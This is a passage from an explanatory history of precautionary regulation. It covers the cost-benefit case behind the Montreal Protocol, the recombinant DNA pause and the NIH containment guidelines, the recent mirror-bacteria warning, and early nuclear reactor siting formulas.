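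The size of the benefit depended most on the assumed growth in use. The EPA projected in 1988 that ozone would fall by 50% or more by the end of the twenty-first century with no controls, but by only about 8% if use was frozen at the 1986 level. The Academy's 1976 projection for constant emissions was similar, at 7%. A freeze and a small cut accounted for 93% of the deaths that Moore expected the two steps to prevent, because they stopped the growth that would have caused most of the harm.

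Small differences in the growth rate add up over 65 years. At 2.5% a year, CFC use would grow about fivefold, but at 1.2% it would only double. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) cites projections in which the faster rate produced 90% more harm to health than the slower one.

Most of the projected deaths came from the milder skin cancers. In 1988 the EPA projected that, without controls, Americans born before 2075 would have 178 million extra cases of these cancers, 890,000 extra cases of melanoma and 3.7 million extra deaths. Melanoma could account for at most 890,000 of the deaths, so at least 2.8 million had to come from the milder cancers, which kill perhaps one or two patients in a hundred. A small error in that death rate would change the total by hundreds of thousands. The estimates also changed over time. On the 1988 figures, a treaty like the one signed in Montreal would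 prevent nearly all of the 3.7 million deaths, more than three times Moore's total from fifteen months earlier.

To compare deaths over a century with costs that began at once, the economists converted both into present values:

Present value = sum over all years *t* of (deaths avoided in year *t* × value per life) ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

Here *r* is the discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit counts for less with each year of delay. Moore's memorandum gives only "standard assumptions" for these figures, but dividing the benefits by the deaths gives an average of about $1.3 million per life after discounting. In 1988 the EPA used $3 million per life before discounting and a rate of 2%. At 2%, preventing a death a hundred years from now is worth about 14% as much as preventing one today, and at 6% it is worth 0.3% as much. Raising the rate to 6% reduced the benefits of a treaty like Montreal's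 from about 170 times the costs to about 12 times, the largest effect of any assumption the agency tested.

Moore also assumed that people would not change their behaviour, though fewer would have died if they had stayed out of the sun. In its talking points for the cabinet meeting, the council answered that giving up time outdoors would itself be a serious loss. Better cancer treatment would also have reduced the number of deaths, though possibly at great expense. But Moore left out non-fatal cancers, cataracts and damage to crops, and called the result a lower bound.

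Nobody knew enough to justify a count as exact as 992,900, but the argument for the first step did not need one. At Moore's average value, preventing about 9,700 deaths would have paid back the full $13 billion, so the freeze would still have been worth its cost if the estimate had been a hundred times too high. Slower growth in CFC use would have weakened the case less than one might expect, because a freeze costs less when industry plans less expansion. The calculation for the second cut, which the cabinet was arguing about, was more sensitive to errors.

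### The dispute in Reagan's cabinet

The American negotiators' instructions of November 1986 called for an early freeze, followed by long-term reductions of up to 95%, subject to regular reviews of the evidence. Early in 1987, officials who thought this excessive began to reopen the question. They included the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and staff from the Commerce and Agriculture departments, the White House budget office and the president's science office. In a February 1987 memorandum quoted by the National Security Archive, Paul Gigot, then a White House Fellow, asked whether the administration had ever decided that the science "justifies a phase-down".

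By May the argument was about a draft by the chairman of the international talks. It proposed a freeze at 1986 levels, an automatic cut of 20% four years after the treaty took effect, and a further 30% cut after a review of the science. The draft offered two options for the last cut, which would happen either after six years only if a majority of members voted for it, or after eight years unless two-thirds voted to stop it. The choice determined whether supporters or opponents of the cut would have to make the case, so if the evidence was still inconclusive after the review, the first option would probably leave CFC use unchanged, and the second would reduce it.

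Hodel wanted to delay controls until scientists agreed, and argued that a treaty would fail if major producers stayed out. Some opponents suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. According to Benedick, the ridicule that followed hurt their cause. The State Department and the EPA replied that companies could achieve a 20% cut with recycling and other existing methods, so it would give them little reason to develop new chemicals, while a larger and more certain cut would. Moore's figures left out this benefit of the second step because they included only the deaths that the extra 30% would directly prevent.

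The economists' analysis was influential because they were not inclined to support environmental rules. In the talking points in *Domestic Policy Council with the President* (1987), the Council of Economic Advisers admitted that it had been sceptical at first because environmentalists had raised too many false alarms. It also warned that if talks failed, Congress or the courts might force controls on the United States alone, leaving American companies with costs that foreign producers would avoid. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concluded that economic arguments played "a significant role" in the decision.

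The cabinet met on 20 May but did not resolve the dispute. Secretary of State George Shultz then wrote to Attorney General Edwin Meese, who chaired the group, warning that a reversal could reopen the entire negotiation and asking to take the matter to the president. Meese answered that every cabinet member should be heard. On 18 June both sides presented their arguments to Reagan, who wrote in his diary that day, "Right now I don't have the answers."

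Six days later, Reagan initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported, including the 30% cut that would take effect unless two-thirds of members voted against it. The cabinet had good evidence for how the options compared, but no document explains what changed in those six days. Benedick gave much of the credit to Shultz's private interventions. The National Security Archive thinks the cost-benefit analysis must also have mattered, and mentions speculation about the president's skin cancers, which doctors had removed in 1985 and 1987.

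### Why did the treaty succeed?

Haas, who interviewed more than thirty-five people involved in the issue between 1988 and 1990, gives most of the credit to an "epistemic community", a network of experts and officials in several countries who shared a view of what caused the problem and what to do about it. They supplied governments with information, won over individuals and gained positions where they could influence decisions. According to Haas, they had the most effect through the United States and DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, because other governments and companies had to respond to what those two did.

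There is direct evidence of such influence. Robert Watson, who managed NASA's upper-atmosphere research, was one of three people listed to brief the cabinet in May 1987. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) describes a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, that Benedick used to persuade sceptical companies that the threat was real. But Hodel and his allies could hear the same briefings and remained opposed, so access to officials did not guarantee persuasion.

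Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) partly answers this difficulty. It argues that scientific findings did not point to one policy, and that much depended on the people who selected and presented them to officials. For example, the cabinet papers projected that ozone would fall by 2% by about 2010 if CFC emissions grew by 1% a year. They also projected nearly a million avoidable deaths, which sounds much more serious. Both figures came from the same kind of modelling, but the first covered about two decades and the second covered the lives of everyone born in the United States until 2075.

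Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) puts more emphasis on formal assessments, in which large groups of experts review a subject and report what they agree on. The international assessment of 1986, nearly 1,100 pages long, made it harder for a government to choose whichever model suited it, though it did not show that CFCs had caused any ozone loss. After 1987, panels of engineers assessed substitutes and found that companies could replace CFCs faster than most people had thought. The panels' work explains why the treaty grew stricter better than why countries signed it.

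Grundmann doubts that science drove the policy at all, and considers the most important scientific report on long-term ozone loss to be that of the Ozone Trends Panel, which appeared after the treaty. Commercial interests seem a better explanation. American producers had lost much of their spray-can market in the 1970s and complained that European rivals had gained an unfair advantage. A treaty would impose similar limits on everyone. Five companies in four countries dominated the world's production, so few firms had to change course.

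The timing of American industry's change of position supports part of this. The American coalition of producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986, while European companies were still resisting. European producers were also close to their governments. Benedick recalls an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, the French manufacturer. Producers could even profit from limits on CFCs, because scarcity would raise prices. The EPA calculated that if the government imposed limits by giving producers quotas, customers would pay those producers an extra $1.9 billion to $7.3 billion by 2000.

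A ready substitute is a less plausible reason for DuPont's support of a treaty, because the company estimated that replacements would cost two to five times as much as CFCs and take five or six years to reach the market. The cabinet's staff thought ten years more likely, because new compounds needed toxicity tests and new factories. Customers had little reason to buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were freely available. A treaty gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, and once they expected controls, they had an interest in making those controls international.

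Grundmann is right that observed ozone loss did not produce the treaty, since scientists confirmed the loss too late. Science still mattered, because officials were acting on projections. If scientists had not identified the mechanism of ozone depletion, there would have been no lawsuit, no estimate of future deaths and no reason for companies to fear regulation. But scientific evidence alone cannot explain why American and European officials drew different conclusions from it for more than ten years. The Clean Air Act explains much of that difference. The cabinet's staff noted that the Act set a lower threshold for action than other environmental laws, and the court's deadline of December 1987 meant that, without a treaty, the United States might impose controls while Europe did not.

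The Europeans signed for other reasons. They were divided, and the United States made use of their divisions. Belgium and Denmark privately supported the American position by July 1987. The treaty also restricted trade with countries outside it, so an exporter that refused to join risked losing customers. US senators had introduced bills to the same effect, and Benedick told a hearing in May 1987 that they had helped the negotiations. The Europeans also won a concession, since the final terms required a cut of 50% rather than the 95% that the Americans had first proposed.

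### A treaty designed to tighten

The negotiators expected the evidence to change. The chairman's draft provided for a review of the controls in 1990 and every four years after that, with a panel of scientists meeting at least a year before each review. Members could add or remove chemicals or change the size of the cuts without negotiating a new treaty. This made it easier for governments to sign while they still disagreed about the science, because both those who feared large ozone losses and those who thought the danger exaggerated had a way to change the limits later.

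Aircraft measurements in 1987 linked the Antarctic ozone loss to chlorine. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel found that ozone had also fallen by small but significant amounts over North America, Europe, the Soviet Union, China and Japan between 1969 and 1986. Benedick describes CFCs as by then guilty "beyond dispute", while Grundmann, citing Litfin, holds that the panel agreed on the decline but not on its causes. The two accounts are probably compatible, because the evidence differed by region. Scientists had measured the chemistry inside the Antarctic hole, but over the middle latitudes they had a trend that fitted the theory and less direct evidence of its cause.

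In September 1988, before the treaty had taken effect, the head of the EPA called for a complete end to the use of CFCs, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) reported. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), which combined the findings of the treaty's expert panels, compared several ways to end their use. In June 1990, 93 countries agreed to phase out the main ozone-destroying chemicals. The treaty initially limited eight substances and eventually covered more than ninety. Companies found replacements sooner and more cheaply than estimated in 1987. AT&T, for example, began to clean circuit boards with a compound made from citrus fruit.

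The atmospheric models had underestimated ozone loss, whereas sceptics had feared they would exaggerate it. They had predicted almost no loss by the 1980s over the regions where the Trends Panel found it, and they had missed the Antarctic hole. Chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect on ozone before the spring losses suddenly began. By 1988 the level was about 3 and rising. Scientists now calculated that holding it there would make the hole permanent, so countries would have to bring chlorine down to 2 parts per billion or less.

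## Why was recombinant DNA research restricted when no one had fallen ill?

The biologists who halted some of their own experiments in 1974 had no estimate of the harm they feared and no model that could produce one, whereas officials in the ozone debate had a number to argue about. The biologists could describe how a laboratory organism might hurt people, but they knew they lacked much of the information needed to judge the danger. Two years later the NIH responded to their concerns with detailed rules, which it had begun to relax by the end of 1978.

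### The technique and the fear

Most of a bacterium's genes are on its chromosome, but many bacteria also contain plasmids, small loops of DNA that copy themselves separately. In 1972 researchers in California found that an enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA, leaving "sticky" ends that will join to any other DNA cut the same way. A biologist can open a plasmid with such an enzyme, mix it with cut DNA from a frog or a person, and put the hybrid loop into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too. The product is still overwhelmingly a bacterium, and Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, put the added DNA at less than one part in a thousand.

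The alarm began before this easy method existed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to use a monkey virus called SV40 to carry genes into animal cells. At a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York in June 1971, his student Janet Mertz described the plans, which included putting SV40 genes into the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, one of the instructors, feared that a laboratory worker might swallow bacteria carrying tumour genes, and that the bacteria or their genes might then settle in the gut and spread.

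Pollack telephoned Berg on 28 June. He and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, also drafted a letter to two journals, calling the dangers of such work "immense". According to *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), they never sent it because they feared retaliation from their director, James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Berg consulted other scientists, some of whom thought the danger was exaggerated, and that autumn he postponed the step involving *E. coli*.

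### From a telephone call to a worldwide pause

Berg then organised a conference on the hazards of tumour viruses in January 1973 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Fredrickson (1991), the NIH director who later issued the rules, reports in his history *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the experts reviewed the viruses then in laboratories and found no proven case of one causing human cancer. They also had data from several million people who had received early polio vaccine, some of which contained live SV40 because manufacturers grew it in monkey cells. There had been no visible change in cancer rates, but the scientists agreed that only a fuller study could settle the matter, since a cancer may take decades to appear.

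This reassurance applied only to SV40 as a virus, not to SV40 genes in a bacterium, and within months the new enzyme had made such combinations easy. At a meeting in New Hampshire in June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described how he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had joined two plasmids that made bacteria resistant to different antibiotics. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to lead the study.

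Berg and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, reportedly said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. In July, Berg and ten others published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), now usually called the Berg letter. They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until the hazards were better understood or the molecules could be prevented from spreading. The first would give bacteria resistance to an antibiotic, or the ability to make a toxin, that they did not naturally have. The second would link DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

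The letter was more lenient about a third kind of experiment, joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids. It asked scientists to weigh such work carefully because many animal cells contain "sequences common to RNA tumor viruses", as quoted in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The letter also asked the NIH to form an advisory committee and called for an international conference.

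The signatories had no evidence that anyone had been hurt, but they had reasons to act quickly. The technique was so useful that many more laboratories would soon adopt it, and many of the newcomers were chemists with little training in handling germs. Workers still sucked cultures into glass tubes, with a cotton plug between the liquid and their mouths. Asking researchers to wait was also less disruptive in 1974, when a handful of groups could do the work, than it would have been a few years later.

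According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause, the first of its kind in science. In Britain the Medical Research Council, which paid for much of the work, in effect banned the listed experiments. The British public had a recent reason to worry about laboratories. In March 1973 a technician caught smallpox at a London laboratory and passed it on outside, and two people died (Peterson, 2010, *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*).

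### What evidence did the scientists at Asilomar have?

About 150 people, nearly all of them molecular biologists, met again at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975. For a recombinant organism to cause an outbreak, it had to escape from a laboratory, then either survive in people or pass its foreign genes to bacteria that could. Those genes then had to cause harm. The evidence for these steps varied widely.

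Escape from the laboratory was the best-documented part of the risk. The London smallpox case was a recorded incident involving an ordinary germ, and the NIH had named one of its buildings in memory of researchers who had died of infections caught at work.

Participants knew most about the survival of K-12, the strain of *E. coli* commonly used in laboratories. Doctors had taken it from a patient in the 1920s, and after half a century in laboratories it grew poorly in the human bowel. Two British scientists, Ephraim Anderson and William Smith, presented experiments suggesting that K-12 seldom passed plasmids to other gut bacteria. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, had sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum on the conditions in which *E. coli* might be dangerous.

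Scientists could do little more than guess whether the foreign genes would do anything. Frog DNA in *E. coli* had produced RNA, the intermediate copy that cells use to make proteins, but nobody knew whether a bacterium could make working proteins from animal genes. In their *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), Berg and the other organisers wrote that "nothing is known" about whether bacteria containing DNA from higher organisms could infect animals or plants. They reasoned by analogy that a hybrid should be treated as at least as dangerous as its more dangerous parent, and that DNA from mammals was more suspect than DNA from frogs because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people.

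Fredrickson describes a meeting that nearly broke down over how much restriction this justified. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the pause to end without detailed restrictions, and Maxine Singer of the NIH asked him what had changed in six months. The British biologist Sydney Brenner asked whether anyone believed the work could be done "with absolutely no hazard". Nobody could promise that about any laboratory work. His question was persuasive partly because the proposed response was mild and let scientists carry on if they took precautions.

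Two ideas made agreement possible. The first was to sort experiments by their likely danger, with stricter precautions for the more worrying ones, instead of arguing about the field as a whole. The second, promoted by Brenner, was biological containment, using bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could not live outside a laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers explained how injured workers might sue and how the labour department might write the rules, which made the scientists more eager to reach a decision themselves. The next day the participants approved the organisers' provisional statement by a show of hands, with four or five against, including Watson and Cohen. A new NIH advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the statement as interim rules.

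### How the NIH matched precautions to guessed hazards

The NIH issued its own guidelines on 23 June 1976 and acknowledged in announcing them that they were stricter than the Asilomar statement (NIH, 1976). *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) explains that containment should start high and come down only on good evidence, because estimates of the hazards were "conjectural and speculative".

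Each permitted experiment had a physical and a biological containment level. P1, the lowest physical level, required the ordinary good practice of a hospital laboratory. P2 added precautions such as safety cabinets for some procedures, and P3 required air to flow inwards to keep germs from drifting out. In a P4 laboratory, scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

The biological containment levels applied to *E. coli*. EK1 used the standard K-12 strain with approved plasmids or bacterial viruses. For EK2, scientists had to alter the bacteria, plasmid or virus so that no more than one in 100 million carriers of the foreign DNA would survive outside special laboratory conditions. One approved strain depended on nutrients that are scarce in nature and was sensitive to sunlight and bile. EK3 required an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals.

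These are some of the levels for "shotgun" experiments, in which a scientist chops up all the DNA of an organism and inserts the fragments without knowing what each one does:

| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys, apes and humans | P4, or P3 with the stronger biological level | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Frogs and other cold-blooded vertebrates, if they make no potent toxin | P2 | EK2 |
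| Harmless plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that already swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |

Suppose a biologist wanted to search human DNA for the insulin gene in this way. The fragments might include a dormant virus or a gene that could act in a person's body, so the guidelines put the experiment in the top permitted class. They allowed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, but by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the biologist had to use one of the few P4 laboratories. With DNA from an embryo, which was less likely to carry viruses, P3 and EK2 were enough. A biologist who first purified a harmless fragment to 99% could also lower either the physical or the biological containment by one level.

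The levels were a ranking based on judgement, because no one had measured whether human DNA was more dangerous than frog DNA, let alone by how much. Containment, however, was partly measurable. The EK2 limit allowed one bacterium in 100 million to survive, so if an accident released a thousand bacteria that just met it, one survivor would be expected in every 100,000 such accidents. This held whatever the foreign gene did, so the NIH could reduce the risk without knowing how harmful the organisms might be.

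The NIH considered even this insufficient for some experiments. It deferred work with DNA from the more dangerous disease organisms and from moderate-risk tumour viruses, and with genes for potent toxins such as botulinum. It also barred scientists from releasing any recombinant organism outdoors.

### Why did the NIH not need a new law?

The NIH paid for most American recombinant DNA research, so it could make safety a condition of its grants. It therefore did not have to prove an "unreasonable risk", as the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to for spray cans. Applicants had to estimate the hazard and describe their precautions, and their universities had to certify that the facilities were suitable. The reviewers who judged the science also checked the safety plan. Other federal agencies that funded such research adopted the same rules.

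The guidelines did not bind private companies, so in July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to find a way to cover everyone. A committee of federal agencies recommended a law the next year. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 and heard more than 100 witnesses, but they disagreed about the details, and no bill reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Many scientists lobbied against the bills. Berg argued in October 1977 that the main House bill would inhibit useful research to control a still-speculative hazard. In 1980 the NIH added a procedure for companies to comply voluntarily.

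Some state and local governments did pass laws. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city council called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 work at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of citizens to review the research. The members included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, and none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed and adopted an ordinance. New York State, Maryland and several other towns also made the guidelines compulsory.

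The Cambridge board reached nearly the same answer as the NIH's experts, which is some evidence that the guidelines did not merely reflect what scientists wanted. However, the board already had the experts' rules when it began, and it had to rely on experts for its facts.

### Why did the rules loosen so quickly?

In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to assess E. coli K-12. According to Talbot, they agreed that the strain is harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA cannot make it cause disease. A germ needs several abilities to make people ill, such as clinging to the gut wall and resisting the body's defences, and one added gene does not supply them all.

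Some of this evidence was already available in 1975. Anderson and Smith had shown data on K-12 at Asilomar, and one of the working groups had made calculations about it, but Fredrickson thinks the debate moved too fast for participants to absorb either. Specialists in gut infections, few of whom had been at Asilomar, took up the question at the Falmouth meeting. Critics are therefore partly right that the scientists could have known better in 1975.

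The restricted research itself also helped reassure scientists. By 1977, those using recombinant DNA had found that the genes of animals and plants are often interrupted by stretches that do not code for protein. Animal cells cut these stretches out of the RNA copy, but bacteria generally cannot, so a random piece of animal DNA in *E. coli* is unlikely to produce a working protein. This made one of the steps toward the feared harm less plausible, and a complete ban on the research would have delayed the discovery.

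The safety record was only limited evidence that the research was safe, just as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful flights were limited evidence that its tenth would succeed. Within about four years of the Berg letter, researchers had completed more than 250 investigations with no sign of harm, but that many harmless investigations rule out only a risk above about 1.2% per investigation. Scientists had also done the work under containment, so the record could not show what would happen without it.

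The NIH proposed new rules in 1977, held hearings, and mailed a revised proposal to more than 2,500 people. The final version of December 1978 lowered the containment for most experiments and exempted some entirely. It also enlarged the advisory committee from its original 14 scientists to 25 members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. After that the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months, usually to relax them. By 1983, according to Talbot, thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

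### The polyoma experiments and their critics

The NIH also tested something close to Pollack's original fear. The polyoma virus infects mice very easily and causes tumours in newborn rodents, so a test using it ought to reveal whether bacteria could deliver a working tumour virus to an animal. A team led by the NIH virologists Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin inserted the virus's complete DNA into plasmids and bacterial viruses and grew these in weakened K-12. They gave the products to mice by mouth and by injection and looked for signs of polyoma infection.

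The team published its results in 1979. The cloned viral DNA was at least ten million times less infectious than the virus itself when injected, and no mouse became infected by mouth, the most likely route for a laboratory worker. The tumour virus was far less dangerous inside this bacterium than in its natural form. European scientists planned a similar test, and advisers to the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO) discussed its design in September 1976 (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*).

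Susan Wright, a historian of science at the University of Michigan, found a transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH scientists planned the American tests. A Grist column hostile to genetic engineering summarizes her criticism. A true worst-case experiment would have used bacteria that thrive in animals. Participants admitted that this made more scientific sense, but they chose weakened bacteria, partly because a frightening result might bring more regulation. One called it "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column adds that some animals developed tumours anyway, that the disturbing results never appeared in a major journal, and that officials told the press in 1979 that the research was perfectly safe.

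The quotations are damaging, but the criticism applies to some parts of the work more than others. The complaint about publication seems too strong, since the team reported its infection tests in *Science* and followed them with a paper there on tumours in hamsters. An occasional infection or tumour after injection is also compatible with the main result, because a large enough dose can infect an animal even if the material is ten million times weaker than the virus. Using weakened bacteria also made practical sense, because it matched what laboratories were allowed to do. Under the 1976 guidelines, a scientist cloning a whole animal virus had to use bacteria of at least the EK2 level.

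Wright's main point still holds. The experiment tested a worst case for the virus but not for the bacterium. It set an upper limit on the danger from polyoma DNA in feeble K-12, but provided much less evidence about sturdier bacteria or other genes. The claim that the whole field was safe had to rest on other evidence, such as the Falmouth consensus. The NIH had in any case made its main revision before the polyoma papers appeared.

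### Were the restrictions worth it?

Some scientists thought from the beginning that the danger was imaginary. Laboratories had to build expensive containment rooms or abandon experiments, and some of the spending soon looked wasted. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe a high-containment facility that European governments built in Heidelberg, which became obsolete almost at once because the rules had been relaxed. Some Europeans also suspected that the Americans had got "some very interesting first results" and were now stopping others from catching up.

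The restrictions delayed research less than these complaints suggest. The pause lasted seven months and covered only some experiments, and the strictest American rules were in force for two and a half years. During those years scientists got bacteria to make somatostatin, a human hormone, and then insulin. Some groups were beaten to a result by competitors or had to work with rat genes instead of human ones, but the field grew rapidly.

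Berg came to think that the caution had helped the research by calming the public and giving everyone the same rules. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) similarly argues that local rules enabled rather than hindered the biotechnology industry in the Boston area, which now has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology firms. This is plausible, because a company can plan around a known rule more easily than around the threat of a ban. But Boston also had Harvard, MIT and plenty of investors, so the industry's success there does not show that the rules were responsible.

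Fredrickson insists that a fair judge must ignore both the later absence of harm and the later benefits, since nobody at Asilomar knew of either. By that test, the pause is easy to defend because it was short, stopped few people from working, and came when a mistake might have been irreversible. The strict rules of 1976 are harder to defend in full, because experts in gut infections could have met in 1975 instead of 1977. But the rules required the NIH to review them at least once a year, which limited the harm from overestimating the risk.

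Other critics thought the restrictions were too narrow. In an open letter to the conference, members of Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, denied that molecular biologists could regulate themselves wisely and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not discuss the letter. Its organisers had also kept biological warfare and the question of whether people should alter genes at all off the agenda. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the intergovernmental treaty banning biological weapons, which came into force a month later.

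Wright's history *Molecular Politics* (1994) argues that leading researchers kept the decisions among themselves by treating the issue as a technical one about laboratory safety. Much uncertainty remained when governments dismantled the controls, so Wright concludes that new evidence alone cannot explain the change, and that commercial hopes and fear of foreign competition must have contributed. Wright supports this with a comparison to Britain, where trade unions had seats on the committee. British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978, until worries about competitiveness brought the two back together.

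There is good evidence that scientists wanted to keep control, including their reaction to the lawyers at Asilomar. This motive explains who made the rules and which questions they left out, but it does not show that the rules were wrong about the hazard. It also fits badly with the NIH's decision in 1976 to be stricter than the scientists had asked. Both Wright and the defenders of Asilomar can be right, because a group may protect its independence by taking a danger seriously. The scientists' self-restraint worked alongside an agency that controlled most of the funding, which matters to people who cite Asilomar as a model for other technologies, including AI.

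### A recent parallel: mirror-image bacteria

Scientists have seldom volunteered to pause their own research since the recombinant DNA moratorium. In 2022, Pollack and Cobb found only one later case, in which 40 virologists paused work on making bird flu spread more easily, at first for 60 days. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld funding from some experiments of this kind, a method the NIH had used earlier.

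In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, asking their colleagues not to create mirror-image bacteria. Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but living things use only one. Proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some mirror-image molecules, which are promising as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. No one has made a whole bacterium from them, and the 38 scientists thought that was at least a decade away. Some of them had hoped to make one but gave up the goal.

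Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, as do the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape many of these defences. It could not digest most ordinary food, but it might live on simple nutrients whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. If it spread, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants at once.

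The evidence for how mirror bacteria could cause harm is in some ways better than Berg's evidence about recombinant DNA was in 1974. Experiments have shown that enzymes break down mirror-image proteins poorly and that such proteins provoke weak immune responses. Nobody knows whether a mirror bacterium would grow fast enough outside a laboratory to be dangerous, and some researchers consider the threat too remote to justify limits that might spread to useful work on mirror molecules. Researchers can test the separate steps, but they cannot run a full test, as the NIH did with polyoma, without building the organism. But waiting would disrupt little work, since no laboratory depends on mirror bacteria and the paper did not call for an end to making mirror-image drugs.

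In the first year after the warning, governments mostly studied the problem. Britain's Government Office for Science published an assessment, and in 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. The committee's advice is not binding, and no government passed a law specifically against mirror bacteria that year.

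## How did officials set safety rules for nuclear reactors before a major accident?

When Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, doctors had been treating radiation injuries for more than half a century. Officials knew that the material inside a reactor could kill people if it escaped, but they did not know how often that would happen or how much would escape. They first relied on keeping reactors far from people, then on strong buildings to contain the material, and eventually on calculations of how likely accidents were.

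### Familiar injuries, unfamiliar accidents

Within a few years of the discovery of X-rays in 1895, investigators had linked radiation to burns, hair loss, sterility and cancer. In the 1920s, young women who painted watch dials with radium and shaped their brushes with their lips developed decaying jaws and bone cancers. After 1945, doctors followed the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and by the early 1950s they were finding more leukaemia than expected.

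Experts had used this experience to set dose limits. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, describe how an American committee recommended a "tolerance dose" for X-ray workers in 1934 because it believed smaller amounts were generally harmless. Genetics experiments weakened that belief. In 1946 a successor committee changed the term to "maximum permissible dose" because it no longer thought any amount was certainly safe, and two years later it halved the limit. It lowered the limit again in the 1950s, when fallout from weapons tests alarmed the public, though it said there was no evidence that the previous level had been dangerous. The limits were therefore already partly precautionary.

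For a reactor to kill people in a nearby town, a fault had to release its radioactive contents, the wind had to carry them, and people had to breathe or swallow them. Doctors had data from past incidents on the injuries that would follow, but nobody had a record of such a release. With recombinant DNA, by contrast, laboratory escapes were well documented but the harm was a guess. Critics could therefore tell Berg and his colleagues that their danger was imaginary, while critics of reactor safety rules could only argue that an accident was too unlikely to worry about.

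Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, officials could regulate nuclear reactors without first proving that they were dangerous. A company had to apply to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) for a construction permit, which the AEC would grant if it had "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk to the public. The company needed a second licence to load fuel. The chairman of the AEC's safety advisers told Congress in 1956 that deciding whether the hazard was low enough was "a matter of competent judgment". The Act also required the AEC to promote nuclear power, so the officials who made these judgements also wanted the plants built.

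### A formula for distance

The AEC's first safety panel, the Reactor Safeguard Committee, dealt with government reactors in the late 1940s. In 1950 it proposed a rule of thumb for how much empty land a reactor should have around it:

*R* = 0.01 × √*P*

Here *R* is the exclusion radius in miles, within which nobody may live, and *P* is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The square root has a rough physical basis. The amount of radioactive material in a reactor rises in proportion to its power, while a drifting cloud thins out roughly with the square of the distance. If a reactor is four times as powerful, people must therefore live twice as far away to receive the same dose.

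| Reactor | Heat output (kilowatts) | Exclusion radius | Area inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small research reactor | 1,000 | 0.3 miles | 0.3 square miles |
| Early commercial plant | 600,000 | 7.7 miles | 190 square miles |
| Large plant of the 1970s | 3,000,000 | 17.3 miles | 940 square miles |

A university could meet the formula with a large field, and the government could meet it even for powerful reactors because it owned huge tracts of desert in Idaho and Washington state. Power companies could not meet it, because a plant producing 3 million kilowatts of heat, which yields about 1 million kilowatts of electricity, would have needed an empty area about three times the size of New York City. Companies also wanted their plants close to customers to avoid the expense of long power lines. Consolidated Edison chose Indian Point, in a village about 25 miles north of New York City, and a group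 led by Detroit Edison chose a site within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo.

### Containment and the "maximum credible accident"

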